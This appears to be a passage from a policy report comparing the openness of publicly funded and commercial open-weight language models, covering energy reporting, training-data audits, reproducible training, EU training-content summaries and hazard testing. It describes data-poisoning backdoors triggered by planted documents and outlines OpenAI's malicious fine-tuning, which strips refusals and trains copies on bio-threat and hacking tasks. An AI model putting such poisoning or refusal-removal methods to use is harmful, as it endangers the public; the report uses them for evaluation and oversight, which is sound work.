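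If it is right, the gap shows very little about how open the smaller model is. Anyone can work out its training computation, about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of thumb. Energy is harder to estimate from outside, but the team has since published more of what is needed. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues report about 225,000 GPU-hours of further pretraining for the smaller model. They assume that each processor module draws 560 watts, which gives

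225,000 hours × 0.56 kilowatts = 126,000 kilowatt-hours

or about 0.13 GWh. Assessors could reasonably give the new 8-billion-parameter model some credit for this.

Even full marks would not make the energy figures precise. EPFL calculated its 5 GWh figure by assuming a realistic run of 90 days on 4,096 processors. The roughly 6 million GPU-hours it recorded for the main run would give only 3.4 GWh, but they exclude failures and other overheads. The figures for Apertus 1.5 vary even more. The logged training runs for both models used about 1.1 GWh, while the computing time allocated to the whole project corresponds to about 5 GWh.

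### Why models with secret data score so well

Ten of the 21 questions in *MÖVE* cover basic facts such as the model's name, release date, size and licence. The average model got about 18 of the 20 points available for these, two-thirds of its total score. Developers did much worse on the questions that matter most to rights holders and regulators, earning 48.4% of the available points for training and data and 11.5% for computing and energy.

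The four questions on training and data also require only descriptions, so a company can get full marks on them by explaining how it selected its text, what it removed and how it dealt with bias. Only one question mentions making training data available, and it requires developers to list any additional assets they have released and the licences for them. A company could therefore score at least 40 out of 42 without publishing any of its training data.

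This design is sensible for a public authority that needs to know what a model is for and under what terms it may use it, but much less helpful to a newspaper that wants to know whether its articles are in the training data. Meta's results show how much the choice of questions matters. Two of its small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, scored 31 out of 42 (74%) in *MÖVE*, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 30 out of 100 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For the index, Wan and colleagues assessed companies' flagship models in 2025, not these small ones, which may explain part of the difference.

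### Can anyone show that the data produced the weights?

Zingg and colleagues argue that users still have to trust the developer even when a model is fully open. All four authors work at ETH Zurich, which helped develop Apertus, so they are not commercial rivals of the project.

Users of an open-source program can sometimes rebuild it from the published code and check that the result matches the official version bit for bit. Nobody can do this for a large language model, partly because repeating the training with the same data and code gives slightly different weights.

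Retraining a model on the same text can produce different weights, a problem that *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) traces to rounding. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the order can change the rounded total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but the same thing happens. If an auditor retrained Apertus and got different weights, the cause could therefore be rounding or undisclosed training text.

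Cost is the other obstacle. Repeating the main training run of the larger Apertus model would take at least 6 million GPU-hours, and very few organisations could or would spend that much on an audit.

Even if users knew that the developers had used the published data, they could not be sure that it was harmless. Research cited by Zingg and colleagues found that a few planted documents can be enough to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase. People cannot read trillions of tokens, and automated tools miss well-hidden cases. If someone found planted text, it would be hard to blame the developer, because a stranger could have put it on a website that the developer later copied.

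Zingg and colleagues conclude that users still have to trust the developer to a significant degree. Their conclusion is convincing for deliberate deception, but few people suspect ETH Zurich or the OpenEuroLLM consortium of planting backdoors. Ordinary mistakes are much more likely in a publicly funded project, and published data is far more useful for finding mistakes than for detecting deception.

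### Mistakes that outsiders can find

Soofi is the best example of outsiders checking a release. During the annealing phase, its developers added a small dataset of paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard tests. Shortly after the release, people examining the published dataset found that it also contained questions from GPQA, a difficult science test the team was using to evaluate the model, so the model had in effect seen some of the test questions during training.

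The error occurred because the team's software selected data by label. Many tests have separate training and evaluation questions, but GPQA has only evaluation questions, stored under the default label "train", so the software took them all. The team missed the error during monitoring because the model's score on the hardest GPQA questions rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, which looked like normal progress. The whole practice dataset made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase.

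Once alerted, the team found that the same error had let questions from three other tests into the dataset, though it had not used those tests to evaluate the model. It removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison and published a corrected dataset. Outsiders could hardly have traced the problem to its source if the data had been secret. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in their index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

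Published data allows other checks that matter for the conditions on public models:

- A publisher can search for its web address or for a sentence from an article.
- A private person can search for their own name.
- A researcher can take a list of websites that blocked AI crawlers and test whether the developer's filter removed them.
- A programmer can read the filter's code and find, for example, that it ignores phone numbers.

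These checks can show that text is in the published dataset, but not that the developer trained on nothing else. If a publisher finds a blocked article in the data, the filter has failed. If the publisher finds none, the developer has probably kept its promise, but it could also have published a clean dataset and trained on another one. Open weights help a little, because outsiders can test whether the model reproduces long modern texts that are missing from the published data. If it does, that would suggest the developer also trained on data it didn't publish.

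Some tools search training data automatically. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute, shows users where wording in an OLMo model's answer also appears in the model's training data. A match doesn't prove that the model took the answer from that document, since common phrases appear in many places, but users can quickly check whether a suspicious passage was in the training text.

Releases are also less open when developers use other models to write or judge training material. Zingg and colleagues note that the Apertus team tuned its model partly on machine-written answers, some of which another language model had scored. If the team publishes those answers, outsiders can read them, but they may be unable to examine the model that wrote them, and Apertus could have picked up that model's biases.

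### Repeating part of the training

An auditor with a modest budget can repeat a small part of the training. They start from a published checkpoint, train on the text that the developer says came next, and compare the result with the following checkpoint. Repeating 1% of the main run would take about 60,000 GPU-hours for the larger Apertus model. For Soofi S, which uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token, repeating 1% would take about 2,500 GPU-hours on newer processors. A university with 64 of these processors could finish in under two days.

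The comparison is only approximate because of rounding. It could reveal that a developer had used a very different dataset, but the effect of a few extra documents would probably be too small to distinguish from rounding differences.

The missing 1% of Soofi's data causes a further problem. In the main phase, the press archive supplied 1.3% of the tokens, and the team mixed its sources evenly. Each training step used about 25 million tokens, so

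25,000,000 × 0.013 = 325,000

tokens in a typical step came from articles that an outsider doesn't have. The gap hardly affects someone searching the other 99% for their own work, but it prevents an exact repetition of almost every step in that phase.

Data can also become unavailable later. A dataset that outsiders have to rebuild from its original sources, such as the first Apertus dataset, becomes harder to check as those sources change. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a Finnish news archive whose operator ended the licence for full-text versions in February 2025.

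### Training that anyone can replay exactly

Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the company Gensyn, have shown that exact repetition is possible for a small model. Their Open-1B has 1.6 billion parameters, and they trained it on 400 billion tokens. They wrote software that performs every calculation in a fixed order on any supported chip, and they published the data, the code and a hash for each training step. An audit of one step works as follows:

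1. The auditor loads the state of the model before the step and the text that it used.
2. An ordinary computer does the work of the original 48 processors one after another, adding the results in the same order.
3. The computer updates the weights and calculates their hash.
4. The auditor compares this hash with the published one. Any difference in the weights, however small, changes the hash.

Volunteers can divide the work of verifying the run, each checking a few of its roughly 85,000 steps. But if together they checked a random 1% of the steps, they would have only a 1% chance of catching a developer who had tampered with a single step.

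The method makes training much slower. Gensyn puts the overhead at about five times the computing time of ordinary training, not counting the time needed to calculate the hashes. With a hash at every step, as in the released run, six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, while standard software processed 1,136,000, or 6.7 times as many. Even at five times the computing time, the main run of the larger Apertus would have taken about 30 million GPU-hours. The Swiss supercomputing centre put more than 10 million GPU-hours into Apertus and related research altogether.

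Gensyn's model also did worse on benchmarks than a similar OLMo model from the Allen Institute. Gensyn used less precise arithmetic to save time and could train on only a tenth as many tokens. Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce the overhead, especially for hashing. For now, the method would suit small public models whose developers value proof more than performance.

Attested training is an alternative that lets outsiders check a developer's claims without repeating the training. The developer trains the model inside a protected part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot alter. The hardware then signs a report identifying the code, the data and the resulting weights, which users can compare with the published files. So far, researchers have shown this to be practical only for small models and for fine-tuning. Users must also trust the chip manufacturer instead of the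 developer. That is awkward for European projects that want to depend less on American suppliers; the Apertus team, for example, trained on Nvidia hardware.

Zingg and colleagues suggest a partial measure that needs much less computing. Before training, the developer would publish a hash of the dataset with a public timestamp, and a public source of random numbers would then determine which documents to use and in what order. The developer could no longer swap the dataset for a cleaner one after a complaint, but outsiders would still have to trust that the training followed the plan. For a public project, the supercomputing centre could provide evidence by recording which files the training job read. CSCS could hardly be an independent witness for Apertus, however, because it helped to build the model.

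### Does publishing data invite lawsuits?

An author who suspects a company of training on her novel usually has to get the model to recite it or obtain the company's records in court. With a fully open model, she can search the dataset and have her evidence in minutes. Zingg and colleagues argue that this increases the risk of lawsuits and has already led some developers to stop publishing their data. Users could also suffer if a developer withdrew a model after a complaint. A government that adopts such a model might make a lawsuit more likely by drawing attention to it.

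Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite three American cases, against Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, all involving models whose training data is not public. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic settled its case for $1.5 billion. Keeping the data secret evidently did not protect these companies from lawsuits, and claimants may prefer to sue a rich company rather than a university.

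There is better evidence that complaints lead developers to withdraw open data. The books in RedPajama, a well-known open dataset, are no longer available because of reported copyright infringement, and the Dutch model GEITje was withdrawn because of its training text. In the EU, publishing training data is itself a legal risk because the exceptions for text and data mining do not cover it.

Zingg and colleagues therefore suggest that open weights and code with closed data may be the best choice for some users. That is reasonable for a company that only wants to run and adapt a model on its own servers. It works less well for a publicly funded model, because people who never use the model also have an interest in what it was trained on. Public funders could ask projects to publish all the text they may lawfully share and to provide a search service for the rest. A journalist could then check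 whether Soofi's press archive contains her articles, which is the question rights holders ask most often, without the project having to release the archive. The service would need to limit how much text it displayed, and outsiders could not use it to repeat the training.

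## What do private open-weight developers do on the same points?

Most companies that release weights keep their training text secret and answer the EU's questions about it in general terms. NVIDIA is the main exception, and the Apertus and Prelude teams both trained on text NVIDIA had published. OpenAI has gone further than the Apertus team in testing for hazards. Before it released open weights in 2025, it trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible and measured how dangerous they became.

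The comparison here covers nine companies. Meta, Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Amazon are American, Mistral is French, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are Chinese.

### The Code of Practice and the training-content summaries

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Amazon as signatories. All four accepted the whole Code, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation, according to Euronews (2025).

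The AI Act requires a public summary of training content whether or not a company has signed. The table combines the list of signatories with the AI Accountability Lab's December 2026 grades for the summaries, from A+ to F.

| Company | Open-weight models | Code of Practice | Training-content summary | Transparency, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Not signed | Yes | B, C+ |
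| Google | Gemma 4 | Signed | Yes | C+, C |
| Meta | Llama, Muse Spark Open | Refused | Yes, for Muse Spark | C, D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | Not signed | Yes | D+, D+ |
| Mistral | Large 4 | Signed | None listed; the older Large 3 has one | C, C for Large 3 |
| Amazon | Ergo | Signed | None listed; Nova 2 Lite has one | C+, C+ for Nova 2 Lite |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Signed | Missing | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Not signed | None listed | None |
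| Moonshot | Kimi | Not signed | None listed | None |

"None listed" is weak evidence of a breach. Maynard, a blogger who collected the summaries, points out that nobody keeps an official register, so the lab has to search for them. Ergo also came out only at the start of December. The case against OpenAI is stronger because the lab considers a summary for gpt-oss mandatory and could not find one. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, three days after the duty took effect, so it had no grace period.

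A company's signature is a poor guide to how much it discloses about its data. NVIDIA has not signed but has the best grades of the nine, and the Apertus team has not signed either. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on overall transparency, but mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies.

### What companies write on the form

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Gemma 4 (2026) shows how a company can fill in every field and still disclose very little. Asked to list its large public datasets, Google answers that they cover "various sectors such as educational, government, legal, and research sectors". It describes the websites it crawled in almost the same words. A newspaper could learn little from these answers beyond the fact that Google trained on the web.

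The AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) scored Google's answers on public datasets 6.9% for transparency and 0% for usefulness, and its answers on data processing 90% for transparency. It also found that the form differed only minimally from the one for Gemini 3 Pro, whose weights are secret. Releasing Gemma's weights evidently did not make Google more open about its training text.

Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Ministral 3 3B, a small open-weight model, lists one public dataset, Common Crawl. Mistral entered "NA" in the field for crawler names, so website owners who want to block its crawlers have to find the names elsewhere. The summary still discloses more than Mistral did before. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's earlier position: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

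DeepSeek has said publicly that it trained its V3 base model on web pages and e-books, but not which ones. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company no points on disclosing how it acquired its data. E-books are an especially sensitive source because authors have sued several American companies over them.

### Robots.txt and older copies

Google, Mistral and NVIDIA all say that their crawlers respect robots.txt, but the statements differ in ways that matter to publishers.

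Google has the most established opt-out. Its common crawlers obey robots.txt, and publishers can also block Google-Extended, a separate setting that controls the use of their pages for AI. Google describes that setting as covering the Gemini models behind certain products and does not mention Gemma. The setting probably covers Gemma too, since it would be odd to exclude a publisher's text from Gemini and use it for Gemma, but the Gemma form should have made this clear.

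Mistral says that its crawlers are designed to respect robots.txt and that its contracts with data suppliers respect opt-outs. NVIDIA follows robots.txt rules where they "constituted a reservation of rights" under the 2019 copyright directive. This wording lets NVIDIA decide which blocks count as objections.

None of the three describes a retroactive filter as specific as the Swiss one. NVIDIA comes closest, stating in its software catalogue that it identifies and removes rights-reserved content after collection. It does not explain there which objections it recognises or how old the removed copies may be.

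The *Harbour Post*, the invented newspaper whose editor blocked only OpenAI's GPTBot in August 2023, would fare differently with each developer:

- The Apertus team deletes all its articles, including those from before the block.
- OpenAI's crawler stays away from August 2023, but that does nothing about articles it has already copied.
- Google can keep using the articles, because the editor did not block Google-Extended.
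- Mistral can get them from Common Crawl, whose crawler she did not block either.
- NVIDIA would have to decide whether a rule against another company's crawler is an objection to all AI training. Its published wording leaves that open.

The companies' practice is not obviously unlawful, but the editor would have to learn the names of all these crawlers to get the same result from the companies that she gets from the Apertus team with a single rule.

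### NVIDIA's data in publicly funded models

NVIDIA released the first Nemotron 3 model in December 2025 together with nearly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, according to Invezz (2025). That is about two-thirds as much text as the first Apertus was trained on.

Nvidia's summary for Nemotron 3 and 3.5 names 22 public datasets, including Common Crawl, a Reddit archive and the openly licensed Common Pile. It also lists 11 private sources and names dozens of models used to generate synthetic data, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The Apertus 1.5 summary doesn't name any models used to generate synthetic data.

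According to the Swiss National AI Institute, Apertus 1.5 used two NVIDIA datasets: Nemotron-CC-v2.1, which contains web text from Common Crawl, and Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v1, which contains program code. Both are released under NVIDIA's own licence, which the institute considers permissive. OpenEuroLLM also used Nemotron-CC for Prelude.

This saved the public projects a lot of work, but they now rely on NVIDIA for part of what they promise about their data. NVIDIA says a substantial proportion of Nemotron's training text is synthetic or rephrased by a model. If the datasets Apertus used contain such text, the Swiss model has probably learned in part from the output of Chinese models. The institute would not have to name those models on the EU form, because the question covers only synthetic data that a provider created itself or had created for it. Rephrasing also makes published data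 harder to search. A journalist who searches for a sentence from her article will not find it if a model has reworded it.

NVIDIA's summary has serious gaps as well. The company gives only two domains that it crawled, github.com and youtube.com. The form asks for the top 10%, so two would be a complete answer only if NVIDIA had crawled about 20 websites. That is hard to believe of a company that used crawlers to gather large-scale web text between 2013 and 2026. NVIDIA also admits that it does not know the names of some third-party crawlers that collected data for it. (YouTube's terms of service generally prohibit automated downloading, but NVIDIA commits itself only to robots.txt and machine-readable metadata.)

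NVIDIA's summary was also late. Version 1.0 is dated 10 August 2026, almost eight months after NVIDIA put the first Nemotron 3 model on the EU market.

NVIDIA is therefore more open about data than some public projects, such as Bulgaria's BgGPT. Apertus still documents provenance better than NVIDIA does, because its team explained exactly which opt-outs it applied and published the code.

### How OpenAI tested for the worst case

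Someone who downloads a model can remove its refusals and teach it new skills. The Apertus team tested copies without refusals, but OpenAI tested for both changes before releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI researchers Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

They called the method malicious fine-tuning. It worked roughly as follows:

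1. They trained a copy of the model to stop refusing harmful requests.
2. For biology, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to improve the copy at tasks related to creating biological threats. The copy could browse the web.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained the model to solve hacking exercises in which it had to find and exploit planted weaknesses.
4. They ran the resulting models through tests of dangerous capability and compared the scores with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and of other companies' open-weight models.

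The retrained copies did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, they were slightly more capable than existing open-weight models. OpenAI treated these results as support for releasing the weights.

Trying to make an open-weight model dangerous is a much better test of its safety than counting refusals, because attackers can modify the model. If OpenAI's engineers could not make gpt-oss very dangerous, a criminal with less money and experience probably could not do so in 2025 either.

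The test has weaknesses. OpenAI chose the fields, the training method and the acceptable level of risk, and then decided for itself whether to release the model. The weights also stay online while training methods improve, so an attacker in 2028 may get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI could in 2025.

No other company among the nine appears to have published an equivalent test of a later open-weight model. The closest work, *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether the effects of data filtering last, but not to decide whether to release a product.

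Repeating OpenAI's test would be difficult for a public project. The Apertus team would need sets of hazardous practice tasks, specialists to grade the answers and computing time for the extra training. The result would probably not be worth the cost for a model as weak at cyberattacks as Apertus 1.5, but the test would be more useful for the model that EUROPA is building.

### Refusal rates and hacking skills

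Other companies have tested open weights for dangerous capabilities with less aggressive methods. Meta's model card for Llama 4 describes tests, designed by experts, of whether the model could help someone plan a chemical or biological attack. When Google released Gemma 3 in 2025, it said it had specifically tested whether the model could help people make harmful substances and found a low risk.

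Mistral's Large 4 shows why such tests are becoming more important. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pitched it to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Mistral also promotes the model's cybersecurity skills, and its announcement of the weights gives Large 4 a score of 51% on an index that measures whether a model can find, reproduce and repair weaknesses in software. Defenders need all three skills, but the first two are also most of what an attacker wants.

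As evidence of safety, Mistral published the share of malicious cyber requests that each model refused:

| Model | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% |

These figures don't show what Large 4 could do if someone removed its refusals. Mistral also ran the comparison itself and reported it in an announcement promoting the model.

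Mistral had little time to test the final version thoroughly. It opened the preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights 23 days later, after three more weeks of training. During that time the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, rose from 28% to 41%. Any hazard test of the preview would have measured a weaker model than the one people can now download.

The AI Act might require adversarial testing of Large 4. The model has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, so by the usual rule of thumb it would reach the systemic-risk threshold after

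10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 49 × 10⁹) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

The EU's public form could not show whether Mistral trained on that many tokens, because the form's highest range for text is "more than 10 trillion".

NVIDIA takes another approach to hazards by filtering its training data. The Nemotron summary describes a model that screens out potentially harmful text, including material on weapons and planning crimes, which the Apertus filters do not target. But a filter that blocks a bomb recipe may well let through an advanced biology paper, and NVIDIA gives no figures on how much hazardous knowledge remains. The summary also mentions red-teaming after training, in a passage that refers to "world generation". Nemotron does not generate virtual worlds, so NVIDIA may have copied the passage from another product's documents.

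Most of the public evidence on the safety of the Chinese models comes from outsiders who tested them after release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) cites independent tests that found the Chinese models far easier to jailbreak than American ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has also measured DeepSeek-V4-Pro's abilities in areas such as mathematics and abstract reasoning. Users can learn about risks from such testing, but it happens too late to affect the decision to release the weights.

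### Why do companies and public projects differ?

The effect of the law is clearest in the timing of the summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major company. By December the AI Accountability Lab had found 80. Google updated its Gemma 4 form on 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office could begin to impose fines. Mistral updated the Ministral form on the same day, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), although the model had been on the market since December 2025. (Mistral's own form gives the year as 2025, which must be a mistake, since the model did not exist yet.)

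The law has been less successful at making companies give useful answers. A detailed list of datasets and domains would help rights holders sue and would help competitors. Either worry could explain why Google's and Mistral's answers are vague. Public projects also risk lawsuits, but they do not depend on selling access to a better model than competitors offer.

Competition helps explain why NVIDIA behaves differently. It earns most of its money from chips, and anyone who trains a model on its free data needs chips. Mistral and OpenAI sell access to models, so their data is part of what they are selling. The Manhattan Institute adds that leading American companies don't release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a model to imitate theirs. It describes American open releases as voluntary and one-off, which makes it hard for developers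 who rely on them to plan ahead.

Applying current opt-outs to old text is cheap compared with training a model, and all nine companies could afford it more easily than the Apertus team could. They have probably not done so because nobody clearly requires it and they would lose training text. Resources matter more for hazard testing, for which OpenAI already had the training software, the specialists and a stronger closed model for comparison.

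Companies also have more reason to test for hazards because their models are more capable. A model that can find weaknesses in unfamiliar software could give an attacker real help, whereas Orange Cyberdefense found Apertus 1.5 of limited use for attacks.

The table shows who requires each condition. The law applies to models on the EU market, and "absent" means no developer in the group is publicly known to meet the condition.

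| Condition | EU-funded projects such as Prelude | Apertus | American and European companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on respecting opt-outs | Required by law | Required by law | Required by law | Required by law |
| Applying later opt-outs to old copies | Absent | Volunteered | Volunteered by NVIDIA, with few details; otherwise absent | Absent |
| Training-content summary | Required by law | Required by law | Required by law | Required by law |
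| Signing the Code of Practice | Absent for OpenEuroLLM | Absent | Volunteered, except by Meta and NVIDIA | Absent |
| Releasing weights | Required by a funder | Volunteered | Volunteered | Volunteered |
| Releasing training data | Required by a funder | Volunteered | Volunteered by NVIDIA; otherwise absent | Absent |
| General safety testing, below 10²⁵ operations | Required by a funder, with no pass mark | Volunteered | Volunteered | Volunteered by some |
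| Adversarial testing, above 10²⁵ operations | Required by law | Required by law | Required by law | Required by law |
| Testing copies without refusals | Absent | Volunteered | Volunteered by OpenAI | Absent |
| Training a copy to be dangerous, as a test | Absent | Absent | Volunteered by OpenAI | Absent |
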